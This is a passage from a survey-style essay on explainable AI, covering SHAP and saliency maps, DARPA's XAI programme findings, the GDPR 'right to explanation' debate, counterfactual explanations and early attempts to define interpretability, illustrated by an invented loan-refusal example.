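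Lundberg and Lee also derived the closeness weights that make LIME's regression produce Shapley values, a version they call Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP gives infinite weight to the case with every feature present and the case with none, so the loan formula would have to reproduce 0.35 and 0.60 exactly. Exact calculation soon becomes impractical as features are added, because the number of combinations doubles with each one and passes a billion at thirty. Analysts usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations or use shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

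*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the uniqueness proof leaves the choice of v open, and that this choice affects the answer. Suppose the bank knows only that an applicant has missed three payments. It could fill in the applicant's debt with the average for all past applicants, or with the average for those who also missed three payments, who probably owe more. If the second choice lowered v(M) from 0.45 to 0.40 and left the other scores unchanged, the attribution for missed payments would go from −0.175 to −0.192. Both answers have all three properties, and the mathematics does not determine which one to give the applicant.

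Lundberg and Lee's evidence that people find SHAP natural comes from small studies with online workers. In one, 52 people read about three men who won $5 together, a prize set by the highest number of questions any of them answered correctly. Their scores were five, four and zero. Shapley values give them $3, $2 and $0. The participants divided the credit in a way that agreed much more closely with SHAP than with the competing methods. This supports SHAP as a way of sharing credit in a game that people already understand, but it doesn't test whether SHAP values help anyone understand a model they can't follow.

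### Saliency maps for images

LIME and Kernel SHAP only need to run a model, but the usual saliency map for an image also requires access to the network's internal calculations. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) measured how much the score for a class, such as "dog", would change if each pixel changed very slightly. One backward pass through the network, of the kind used in training to adjust parameters, calculates this for every pixel at once. The map shows the size of each effect, taking the largest across the colour channels, so bright areas are those where a small change would alter the score most. Such maps were used to locate objects in a 2013 competition, with an error rate of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%, although Simonyan and colleagues' network had been trained only on labels for whole images, without object locations. In *Visualizing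 and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) used a more direct test, covering parts of an image and recording how the output changed. This measures a different effect from changing pixels slightly. For the loan, a gradient would show how much the score moves if the applicant's income rises slightly, not how much her income contributed to the 0.35.

### What the programme found

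DARPA's eleven development teams began work in May 2017, with a separate team for the psychology of explanation and the Naval Research Laboratory as evaluator. Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, who had run or evaluated the programme, reviewed its results in *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021). The programme's researchers had tested explanations on about 12,700 participants. A researcher guided roughly 1,900 of them through the study, and the other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon's crowdworking site.

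Matt Turek, who had taken over the programme in 2019, lists the main findings in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a slide presentation from July 2021. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that gave only decisions. It was less certain whether explanations improved their work. Explanations were useful only if the task was hard enough, and the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. They helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. The slides give no effect sizes, so they do not show how much explanations helped.

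One study shows why the choice of measure matters. A team at Rutgers University worked with GE Healthcare on a system that detects collapsed lungs in medical images and explains its answers with examples it has learned from. Radiologists who used it could predict the algorithm's answer better than the condition itself. This meant they had a good mental model of the system by DARPA's measures, though a patient would care more about the diagnosis.

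Gunning and colleagues also reported evidence against the assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. One example in Turek's slides is a Berkeley technique that compares the parts of an image behind a network's answer with the evidence the network used in training, and revises the answer if they don't match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These gains are modest, and Gunning and colleagues concede that the effect may not hold in every case.

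DARPA had also wanted a computational model that could predict how effective an explanation would be, but Gunning and colleagues call this "a bridge too far", and the psychology team produced descriptive models instead. The organisers dropped the plan to test all the teams on common problems because they decided that exploring many subjects would be more valuable. The evaluators scored the quality of each team's user studies, but without shared problems it is hard to say which explanation method worked best. Gunning and colleagues conclude that there is no universal solution, since different users need different explanations, and that measuring an explanation's effectiveness remains difficult.

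Berkeley researchers also found that people trusted a self-driving system significantly more when they could give it advice than when it only explained itself, a result Gunning and colleagues call "intriguing". It suggests that users want some control over a system as well as an explanation. This desire for control is closer to the governance definition than anything in LIME or SHAP.

### Any model, judged by its explanation

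The methods definition lets the bank keep its network or replace it with a larger one, so success depends on the explanation. To judge explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues checked whether LIME found the features a model used, Lundberg and Lee asked for certain mathematical properties, and DARPA measured the effects on users.

An explanation can do well on one of these tests and still mislead. SHAP attributes a drop of 0.125 in the applicant's score to her debts. She might reasonably conclude that with average debts she would have scored 0.475 and still been refused. But if the eight scores come from replacing values with averages, she would have scored 0.50, enough for approval. The attribution is smaller than the real difference because it also averages over combinations without her missed payments, where debts matter less. She needs a counterfactual explanation to find out what would have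 changed the decision.

The test also depends on whose understanding counts. Turek's slides divide the users of explanations into developers, end users such as service members, and policymakers or regulators. The loan officer fits into one of these groups, but there is no separate group for the people a system makes decisions about. The bank could satisfy every measure in DARPA's plan without ever showing the applicant an explanation.

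## A right to an explanation and an ethical principle, 2016 to 2019

European data protection law focuses on the people a system makes decisions about, whom DARPA's programme left out. In April 2016, four months before DARPA's call for proposals, the European Parliament adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018. Some readers concluded that people could now demand an explanation when an algorithm refused them a loan, while others replied that the regulation contains no such right.

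### What the regulation requires

The GDPR gives rights to the data subject, the person whose data an organisation uses, and imposes duties on the controller, the organisation that decides how to use them. The dispute was about these provisions:

| Provision | When it applies | What the controller owes |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 13 and 14 | When the controller collects data from the person, or within a month of getting them from someone else | Notice of any automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and its significance and "envisaged consequences" for the person |
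| Article 15 | Whenever the person asks | The same information |
| Article 22(1) and (2) | When a decision rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects | Not to make such a decision, unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents |
| Article 22(3) | When the controller relies on the contract or the consent | Safeguards, including at least human intervention and a chance for the person to give her view and contest the decision |
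| Recital 71 | When a decision is of the kind covered by Article 22 | Safeguards that "should include" those in Article 22(3) and also "an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

If nobody at the invented bank reviews the network's scores, the decision to refuse the applicant probably falls under all of these provisions. The bank would rely on the contract or on her consent, and then owe her the information required by Articles 13 to 15 and the safeguards in Article 22(3). But the word "explanation" appears only in Recital 71. Courts use recitals, which form the preamble to an EU law, to interpret its articles, but a recital can't create a duty on its own.

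### The claim and the denial

The claim of a new right came from Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, a short paper for machine-learning researchers. They wrote that the GDPR would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision. According to Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, Goodman and Flaxman first based the right on Recital 71 and later switched to Articles 13 and 14, presumably because recitals are not binding.

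Goodman and Flaxman thought that an adequate explanation would at least relate the input features to the prediction, so that a person could find out which features mattered most, or whether the model was less likely to recommend a loan to a member of a minority. Feature attributions would show which features mattered most, but none of the articles requires them. The paper makes little use of the provisions that would have helped its case most. It doesn't discuss people's right under Article 15 to the same information after a decision. It lists the right to contest a decision among the safeguards in Article 22, but its argument for a right to explanation mentions only human intervention, which is a weaker reason to think that people need to know the grounds for a decision.

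Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied by distinguishing explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. For a credit scorer, the first kind includes which data it uses and what lenders use the score for, and the second includes how it weighed a particular applicant's data. Before a decision, a controller can usually explain only the system. Journalists and officials had been describing a right to have a specific decision explained afterwards, and Wachter and colleagues looked for that right in three places.

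They found that Article 22 lists almost the same safeguards as Recital 71 but omits the explanation. The drafting history suggested to them that the omission was deliberate. In 2013 the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to an explanation in the article itself. In 2014 the Council, which represents the member states, suggested putting it in a recital instead, and the final text did so.

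Articles 13 and 14 require notice around the time the controller obtains the data, before there is a decision to explain. Article 15 has no such time limit, but it uses the same words, and "envisaged consequences" suggests a forecast. The 1995 data protection directive gave people a similar right to know the "logic involved", and most member states had required only general information about the system under it. Wachter and colleagues therefore concluded that the GDPR creates a limited "right to be informed".

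Their argument about Article 22 is persuasive, because it is hard to read a safeguard back into a list after legislators removed it. The recital may offer even less than either side assumed. In the Parliament's draft, "such assessment" meant an assessment by a human, but the first version of Goodman and Flaxman's paper took it to mean one by the algorithm. If the phrase kept the Parliament's meaning in the recital, the applicant would learn why a loan officer upheld her refusal, but not necessarily how the network arrived at 0.35.

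The argument about Article 15 is weaker. Wachter and colleagues concede that its wording alone can't rule out information about a specific decision, because a person can request information at any time, including after a decision. They rely on how countries applied the old directive, but courts had rarely tested the directive's right of access in over twenty years, and the directive did not require the information to be "meaningful".

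### The reply

Selbst and Powles argue that Articles 13 to 15 create a right to explanation, whatever one calls it, and that Article 22 supports this right without being its source. Their argument rests on the word "meaningful": the information has to be meaningful to the data subject, who presumably has no technical training. They propose testing the information by what she can do with it. At a minimum, it should let her exercise her other rights, for example by helping her judge whether she has a discrimination claim. They don't want the law to prescribe a particular kind of explanation, because a fixed rule might exclude useful models that developers could explain in some other way.

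They also object that Wachter and colleagues reject a "right to explanation" in their title and then accept a right to have the system explained. They warn that a company's lawyers would cite the title in court.

Their technical objection is that a trained model is generally deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same output. Someone with a complete explanation of the system and her own data can therefore work out the bank's decision about her, even before the bank announces it. This is clearly true of a simple linear formula.

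It is less helpful for the bank's network, whose parameters determine the applicant's score but would not help her understand it. A summary she could read, such as the average importance of each feature across all applicants, might not describe her case. Selbst and Powles acknowledge this problem for unusual applicants, and answer that such a summary would not be meaningful to those applicants. Their conclusion therefore depends more on their test of what is meaningful than on models being deterministic.

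Draft guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, published in October 2017, supported both sides of the debate over a right to an explanation. Selbst and Powles report that the authorities read Article 15 as implying general oversight, not an explanation of a particular decision. But the authorities also wrote that people can challenge a decision only if they fully understand how it was made and on what basis. The GDPR's text seems to favour Selbst and Powles on this point, because a right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who can't find out its grounds. But the text doesn't specify how much detail an organisation must give, and the EU's Court of Justice did not rule on that until 2025.

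French law was already more specific. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) describe the Digital Republic Act of 2016. The act requires public bodies to disclose, on request, how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about a person, what data it used and, where appropriate, the weights it applied to that person's situation. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it covers algorithms that only advise an official. It doesn't apply to private companies, so a French bank wouldn't have to give the applicant any of this information.

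### The burden of asking

Edwards and Veale doubted that an individual right was the best remedy, however courts interpreted it. In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), they argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use such explanations. Europeans already had a right to see the data that organisations held about them, but mainly journalists and insiders used it effectively. Edwards and Veale compared the right to an explanation with online consent, where users accept policies they haven't read and the company then has legal cover. They warned of a similar "transparency fallacy", in which a right that few people can use gives the impression that the problem is solved.

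Edwards and Veale also suspect that explanations may fail the people who most want them. Someone who thinks a decision is strange may well have unusual data. Methods such as LIME describe a complicated model with a simpler one, which often leaves out how the complicated model treats unusual cases. They note that no one had tested whether the people who most want explanations are also the people whose cases are left out.

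A third difficulty is that some harms are invisible in any single case. Goodman and Flaxman simulated groups of 500 borrowers in which white and non-white people were equally likely to repay, at 95%. The lender approved borrowers only if it could be confident that their true repayment rate was above 90%. When non-white borrowers made up less than 30% of the data, there were too few of them for a precise estimate, and the lender refused them all. It could have accurately told each of them that the estimate was too uncertain, but only a comparison of the two groups would have revealed that the policy excluded every non-white borrower.

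Edwards and Veale propose putting more of the work on organisations, regulators and campaign groups:

- **Impact assessments.** Article 35 of the GDPR requires a controller to assess high-risk processing before it begins. Under draft guidance, meeting two of ten conditions would trigger the duty. The bank's network meets at least two, because it scores people and makes automated decisions with significant effects.
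- **Certification.** Independent bodies could certify a model or the organisation that uses it. The authors are wary of this, because certifiers live on their members' fees. TrustE, a prominent privacy seal, had a history of overlooking its members' data breaches or punishing them lightly.
- **Representative bodies.** Article 80 lets people authorise an organisation to complain for them. It also allows, but doesn't oblige, member states to let such organisations act without waiting for a victim to come forward.
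- **Model depositories.** Outside experts could examine models and their data in a secure place, which would protect trade secrets and personal information.

These proposals would help with the refusals in the simulation, because an auditor could compare the two groups. They would do less for an applicant whose file contains another customer's missed payments. An assessment of the whole system might show that such errors are rare, but she would still need to discover the one in her file. Edwards and Veale accept that individual rights should be among the remedies, and her case is a good reason to keep them.

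### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt, who had denied that the right existed, soon proposed a kind of explanation that companies could give anyway. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) say an explanation should help a person understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result in future. They argue that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic, so a company need not reveal its trade secrets. They propose giving these explanations even when a human takes part in the decision, which goes further than the GDPR.

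Their example of a counterfactual explanation concerns a person refused a loan with an income of £30,000 who would have been offered it with £45,000. The ideal explanation makes the smallest change that alters the result. To find it, they keep the trained model fixed and search for a new input:

arg min over x′, max over λ of: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the person's real data, x′ is a candidate alternative, f is the model and y′ is the target score. The first term penalises alternatives that miss the target score, and d penalises those far from the real data. λ sets the balance between the two. In practice, the method solves for x′ repeatedly, raising λ until the new score is close enough to the target.

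For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes in all the features after dividing each by that feature's typical variation:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation of feature k, is the median distance between people's values for that feature and the feature's median value. Without this scaling, a change of 1 in income would count the same as a change of 1 in missed payments. Adding up absolute rather than squared changes also tends to produce answers that alter only one or two features, which are easier to read.

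For the applicant, y′ is 0.50. Suppose that the network would give her 0.44 with two missed payments and 0.52 with one, and that the median absolute deviation for missed payments is 1. The quantity to be minimised is then:

| λ | Three missed payments (0.35) | Two (0.44) | One (0.52) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 1.04 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 1.36 | 2.04 |
| 400 | 9.00 | 2.44 | 2.16 |

At λ = 10, changing nothing minimizes the objective. At λ = 100, the minimum is at two missed payments, which still isn't enough for approval, and at λ = 400 it is at one. The bank can stop there and write: "You were refused because you had three missed payments. With one instead of three, you would have been approved." Unlike a LIME formula, this explanation is not an approximation, and the bank can check it by running the network twice.

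The search has to be limited to whole numbers, or it might return 1.25 missed payments. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had the same problem with a small network that predicted the grades of first-year law students from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but their first counterfactuals contained values such as 0.3 and −0.4. They fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer result.

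The corrected version also exposed a bias. It calculated what would have to change for each of five students to get an average predicted grade. For the three white students, only the exam score had to change. For the two Black students, race also had to change to white. A counterfactual can therefore provide evidence that a decision depended on race. But one that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on.

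Which facts the explanation describes depends on how distance is measured. Suppose that past applicants had average debts of 30% of income. The applicant, whose debts are 50% of her income, would also have reached 0.50 with average debts. If the median absolute deviation for debts is 8 percentage points, this change has a distance of 2.5, so the bank would tell her about her missed payments, where the change has a distance of only 2. If the deviation is 12 points, the distance for debts falls to about 1.7 and the bank would tell her about her debts instead, though both explanations are true of the same network.

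### When the past cannot change

The answer "one instead of three" is accurate and may be useful as an explanation of the refusal, but it gives the applicant no recourse because she can't go back and make the payments. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell recognise that a counterfactual may depend on a correct fact that the person can't change, and they suggest offering several different counterfactuals. A counterfactual about her debts would give the applicant something to act on. She would have to repay 9,000 to bring them from 50% to 30% of her income of 45,000.

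Even this doesn't guarantee her a loan. The calculation holds her income and payment record constant, but she might have to miss another payment to find the 9,000. It also applies only to the current network, which the bank may have retrained by the time she reapplies. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell deliberately avoid modelling how one feature affects another, because accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. This makes the method practical, but the omission matters more for recourse, where a person has to act on the explanation, than for explaining a past decision.

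A fact the customer can't change may be the useful one if she wants to contest the decision. If the three missed payments are really another customer's, the letter about them would alert her to the error, and a letter about her debts would not. Counterfactuals were meant partly to help people check their data for mistakes, but the closest counterfactual won't necessarily include the mistake. To support both aims, a bank would have to tell her how to get approved and also list the facts it had used.

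Article 22(3) of the GDPR explicitly gives her the right to contest the decision, but no article requires the bank to tell her how to succeed next time.

### Explicability as a principle

While lawyers argued about the GDPR, governments, companies and professional bodies were publishing ethical principles for AI. Luciano Floridi, who had co-written the paper denying that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, worked with Josh Cowls to compare six sets of these principles in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society* (2019). They found that four principles from medical ethics covered much of the material: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy, and justice. They added a fifth, explicability, which covers both how a system works (intelligibility) and who is responsible for the way it works (accountability).

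The second part extends explainability beyond what DARPA had asked for. LIME or SHAP might help explain how the bank's network works, but no analysis of the network could identify who is responsible for it, because that depends on how the bank assigns duties to its staff.

The principle soon entered official documents. *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability* (2023) recounts that the European Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. Floridi was a member. The group's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, made explicability one of four principles. The guidelines called for decisions to be explainable, as far as possible, to the people they affect, because those people can't properly contest them otherwise. The group accepted that it isn't always possible to explain why a black-box model produced a particular output. In such cases it allowed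 other "explicability measures", including audits, records that make a system traceable, and clear communication about what the system can do.

That concession separates the governance definition from the other two. The bank would fail under the methods or design definition if no one could explain the 0.35, but it might still meet the principle in the group's guidelines by other means, as long as the system as a whole respected people's fundamental rights.

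The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019. One of them, on transparency and explainability, calls for plain information about the factors and logic behind an outcome, so that people harmed by it can challenge it. The OECD made accountability a separate principle. This is partly a choice about how to organise the list, but an organisation could claim to follow the explainability principle without naming anyone responsible, which Floridi and Cowls's definition of explicability wouldn't allow.

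In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019), Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena reviewed 84 documents setting out principles for AI. Transparency appeared in 73 of them, more than any other principle, though no principle appeared in all 84. However, the researchers counted explainability, interpretability, communication and disclosure as transparency, and the documents differed on what organisations should reveal and why. The count is good evidence that organisations wanted to endorse openness, but they may still have disagreed about what an explanation is.

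### From a movement to duties

The description of explainable AI as a movement comes from Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey, which later papers cite for several incompatible definitions. Their wording is more tentative than those papers suggest. They observe that explainable AI has no generally accepted definition, and that the term "tends to refer to the movement, initiatives, and efforts" prompted by concerns about transparency and trust, "more than to a formal technical concept". The remark describes how people were using the term, in a survey that is mostly about techniques. It does not assign duties to anyone or mention a right to challenge decisions.

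The governance definition needs those additions, which came from the law and the ethical guidelines. A 2019 study for the European Parliament treated explainability as a means of achieving fairness and good governance, according to *Algorithmic Governance for Explainability*. *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) lists "algorithmic auditing" in a table of explainability requirements in EU law. These audits test whether a system works as intended and doesn't produce discriminatory or unjustified results. The findings go to designers and certifiers, so an audit can count as explainability in this sense even if no borrower reads it.

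Explanation can also include documentation. SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, quotes a report by Norway's data protection authority, which expects organisations to be able to explain and document that they handle personal data lawfully. If the authority suspects an organisation's account is wrong, it can ask the organisation to demonstrate how its system works. The EU's AI Act later set more detailed documentation duties.

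Under the governance definition, the bank should carry out an impact assessment before it uses the network, keep records that an auditor can check, name a person responsible for the system, and let refused applicants appeal. Selbst and Powles report that, under the data protection authorities' draft guidelines, a human reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the available data, so a clerk who merely confirms the network's score would not meet the standard.

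A competent reviewer could check the bank's payment records and discover that the missed payments belong to someone else, without knowing anything about the network's parameters. If the missed payments were the applicant's own and she objected that the network had given them too much weight, the reviewer would need an explanation of the score to answer her, which neither the impact assessment nor the appeals procedure would provide.

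## First attempts to define the terms, 2016 to 2021

In 2016 researchers had no agreed way to tell whether they had explained a model's output. Many papers called a kind of model "interpretable" without defining the word, as Lipton complained in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). He thought the word covered several distinct ideas. Over the next five years computer scientists and philosophers tried to distinguish these ideas, but they disagreed even about whether "interpretable" and "explainable" are synonyms. *A global taxonomy of interpretable AI* (Graziani, Dutkiewicz and colleagues, 2022) lists six papers that equate the two words and eight that separate them.

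### Goals that accuracy leaves out

Developers usually judge a model by its errors on past cases that they kept out of training. Lipton reasoned that people also want models to be interpretable because this measure doesn't capture everything they care about. He found five motives for wanting interpretability in the literature: trust, the search for causes, use in new conditions, information for a human decision-maker, and fairness.

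Trust is a weaker motive for explainable AI than it seems. If trusting a model only means expecting it to be right most of the time, good test results are enough. But a bank considering letting a model work unsupervised should also care about which cases it gets wrong. If the model fails mainly on cases that a loan officer would have got right, the bank has a reason to keep the officer.

Lipton illustrates new conditions with the credit scores produced by the company FICO. Borrowers can improve their debt ratio, one of the features FICO uses, by asking for higher credit limits and spending no more than before. This doesn't make them more likely to repay, so the score may predict repayment less well once enough people do it. Tests on older data would not reveal this decline.

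Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned similar reasoning into a general rule. They call a system interpretable if someone can explain or present it in terms that people understand, and they argue that people need interpretability when they can't fully specify what they want from the system. This incompleteness differs from uncertainty. Engineers may be unsure of a missile's position, but they can calculate how unsure they are. A lender who wants a "fair" model for loan approvals may be unable to write fairness into the training objective, and may overlook a bias. An explanation gives people a chance to notice what they left out.

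By this rule, a system needs no explanation if its mistakes have no serious consequences, or if engineers have tested it so thoroughly in practice that people trust it. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention ad servers, machines that sort mail by postal code, and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies however well the controller has tested the system.

### Three kinds of transparency

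Lipton also divided the ways of making a model interpretable into those that make the model itself transparent and those that explain it afterwards. Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, found the field still divided this way eight years later.

Transparency in Lipton's strictest sense is simulatability: a person can contemplate the whole model at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. The bank's network fails. At one multiplication a minute, eight hours a day, its ten thousand parameters would take about 21 days. But suppose the bank had a much smaller network, with only two intermediate sums:

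a = missed payments + 4 × (debts ÷ income) − 2, or 0 if that is negative

b = income in thousands − 40, or 0 if that is negative

score = 0.60 − 0.10 × a + 0.01 × b

For the applicant, a is 3 and b is 5, so her score is 0.60 − 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35. Anyone who understands the linear formula can follow this calculation.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether income is above 43,000, in which each answer determines the next question. Trees are a standard example of an interpretable model, and DARPA's chart put them at the explainable end. Yet a tree that is 20 questions deep can have 1,048,576 endpoints, too many for anyone to contemplate at once, so it fails a test that the small network passes.

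The tree is more simulatable when judged by the work needed for one prediction, because each applicant answers only 20 questions. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may come in two forms, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work per prediction. At the bank, an applicant could check her own path through the tree, but an auditor looking for unfair rules would have to read a million paths. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not interpretable by nature, since any of them can grow too large.

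Decomposability, his second kind of transparency, means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. In the linear formula, one missed payment subtracts 0.10. In the small network, the quantity a mixes missed payments with debts and has no obvious name. But even a weight with a plain meaning can mislead. A model of flu risk may associate vaccination with more flu or less, depending on whether its other inputs identify infants, old people and people with weak immune systems.

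Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on unseen data, but no one can guarantee in advance that training a deep network will work on a new problem. A bank that retrains its model every month has reason to want such a guarantee, but it would not help a refused borrower understand her score.

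Linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, and those inputs are harder to interpret than the raw data a network can use. This means linear models are not more interpretable in every sense. Lipton therefore wants anyone who calls a model interpretable to say in what sense it is.

People have none of these three kinds of transparency. They explain their decisions afterwards, possibly through a different mental process from the one that made them. Lipton compares this to post-hoc explanation, which he divides into text, visualisations of what a model has learned, local explanations such as LIME and saliency maps, and examples of similar cases. For example, the bank could show its loan officer the past applicants whose data produced nearly the same values inside the network.

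These explanations don't reduce accuracy, but they can mislead, as people's explanations can. Lipton points to evidence that when universities and employers attribute a choice to "leadership" or "originality", the words often disguise racial or gender discrimination. Developers who tune a system to produce explanations that people like could end up with explanations that hide the real reasons in the same way.

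### Tests with and without people

Lipton asked researchers to show that a post-hoc explanation achieves a stated aim. Doshi-Velez and Kim worked out how they might do so, at three levels of realism. The loan examples here are invented:

| Level | Who takes part | A test for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Experts doing the real task | Whether loan officers catch more wrongful refusals when they see the explanations |
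| Human-grounded | Lay people doing a simpler task | Whether volunteers can predict the network's score from the explanation, or say what would change it |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Whether one rule list is shorter than another that predicts equally well |

Experiments on the real task give the strongest evidence, but they are slow and expensive. Doshi-Velez and Kim want these experiments to include explanations written by people as a baseline. Tests without people are cheap, but they depend on a prior assumption. For example, counting the rules in a model makes sense only after someone has shown that people understand short lists of rules better than long ones.

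Success at one level doesn't guarantee success at another. For example, the radiologists in DARPA's study of collapsed lungs would have done better at predicting the algorithm's output, a human-grounded test, than at making the diagnosis.

To find out when an easy test can replace a realistic one, Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns, and a measured result in each cell. One set of tasks would be lending discrimination cases, where the system's output has to help a lawyer. They admitted filling the table would be expensive, because each cell needs its own experiment.

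### What people expect from an explanation

Researchers could save some effort by starting from what is already known about how people explain things to each other. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) objected that most researchers relied on their own intuitions instead. He argued that the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of what will help the public. He surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew several findings from them.

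People usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. Miller calls this alternative the foil. If a program labels a picture as a spider and the user expected a beetle, it is enough to say that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. The number of eyes and wings is unnecessary detail. If the user expected an octopus, the number of legs wouldn't explain the label, because an octopus also has eight limbs.

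People also select only one or two of an event's many causes to explain it. Both faulty seals and oxygen in the atmosphere were necessary for the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, but only the seals seem to explain it, because oxygen is present at every launch. People adapt their selection to the listener. In one experiment, volunteers read a police report about an assault in a school fight and explained the assault to a partner. They tended to choose causes they believed the partner didn't know about.

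Finally, people find statistical explanations unsatisfying unless they include a cause. The bank could say that borrowers with three missed payments often default, but the applicant would probably still want to know why.

These findings are a reason not to send her a list of feature weights. SHAP gave −0.175 for her missed payments, −0.125 for her debts and +0.05 for her income. Miller would call such a list causal attribution, which is only part of explaining. The list does contain a contrast, between her 0.35 and SHAP's starting value of 0.60, but she is unlikely to have asked about it. Suppose the bank approved a colleague, with 0.52, who has the same income and debts but has missed only one payment. If she asks why the bank approved him and not her, her two extra missed payments are the whole answer. Her debts don't explain the difference, yet SHAP assigns them −0.125 whatever she asks.

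The surplus numbers may do harm. Miller describes experiments by Tetlock and Boettger in which people predicted a student's grades after learning that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. When the researchers added irrelevant facts about him, the predictions became less extreme. In a later experiment, the effect disappeared when participants knew that the facts were chosen at random. This suggests that people normally assume that what they are told is relevant. A bank that listed 200 weights might therefore weaken the impression left by the two that mattered. The studies concern human behaviour and everyday events, so they give reason to expect this effect with feature weights but did not test it.

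Selection also has a drawback, because the bank may leave out the fact it has wrong, such as missed payments that were really another customer's. Zerilli nevertheless argues that XAI is broadly right to put interpretability ahead of completeness. The applicant could recover some of what the bank left out if she could ask further questions. In an imaginary dialogue written by Miller, the user asks how the program determined that the animal has eight legs, and the program highlights the legs it counted. The applicant could likewise ask which payments she had missed, and an honest answer would expose the error.

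Miller also suggests that if the aim is to win a person's trust, a convincing explanation may sometimes be better than one that is more likely to be true. That would serve a borrower badly when deciding whether to object, and it is close to the danger Lipton described.

### Whether an explanation has to be understood

Researchers who tried to define explainable AI itself disagreed about how much depends on the person receiving the explanation. In *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?*, Doran, Schulz and Besold (2017) first searched ten years of conference papers for words such as "explain". Researchers in natural language processing tended to use these words near "features" and "examples", while researchers on neural networks tended to use them near "methods" and "algorithms". A word search is a crude tool, but the results fit their view that different fields meant different things.

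They call a system interpretable if a user can study and understand how it mathematically maps inputs to outputs. A comprehensible system can remain opaque, but it produces words or images along with its output, and the user works out an explanation from them. A doctor should be like an interpretable system when she explains to colleagues the steps from test results to diagnosis, and like a comprehensible one when she tells a patient the main signs.

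Doran and colleagues argue that neither kind of system explains anything by itself, because two users may construct different explanations from the same material. They reserve "truly explainable" for a system that also does the reasoning, by combining the words a model produces with a store of knowledge about the subject. At the bank, such a system might take "missed payments" from the network, find in its knowledge store that these usually signal a shortage of money, and present the refusal as the conclusion of an argument.

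XPLAIN did something similar for digitalis, but its reasons came from the record of how another program had built the dosing program. A reasoning system attached to the bank's network could produce a sensible argument unconnected to how the network arrived at 0.35, and Doran and colleagues propose no check against that.

In their survey, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues call DARPA's wording incomplete because it mentions understanding and trust but not other purposes, such as fairness or finding causes. They define an explainable AI as one that, for a given audience, "produces details or reasons to make its functioning clear or easy to understand". Because this definition depends on the audience, the same network could be explainable to a loan officer but not to an applicant, and the bank would have to say which one it meant. Sokol and Flach (2021),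 in *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, likewise connect understanding with the recipient's background knowledge.

The definition does not explicitly require the details to be true. Earlier in the survey, Barredo Arrieta and colleagues associate explainability with "an accurate proxy of the decision maker", but their final wording omits this condition. Murdoch and colleagues (2019) judge an interpretation both by its descriptive accuracy, which is close to faithfulness, and by its relevancy to a particular audience.

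Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, take the opposite approach and define explanation without reference to an audience. They argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complex they are. Philosophers of science have long held that one way to explain an event is to deduce it from laws and facts. The paper applies this to an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms. Someone could deduce the network's answer from all its weights, the numerical representation of an image, and the rule that it chooses the most probable category. The deduction would be enormously long, but they argue that it would still be an explanation. They make similar arguments for explanations that cite statistics, causes or mechanisms.

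In their view, complexity reduces understanding, which depends partly on the person. They call turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand "interpretation", and they count LIME and SHAP as ways of doing this. If they are right, DARPA's chart had the wrong label, because accuracy may have to be traded against understandability but never against explainability.

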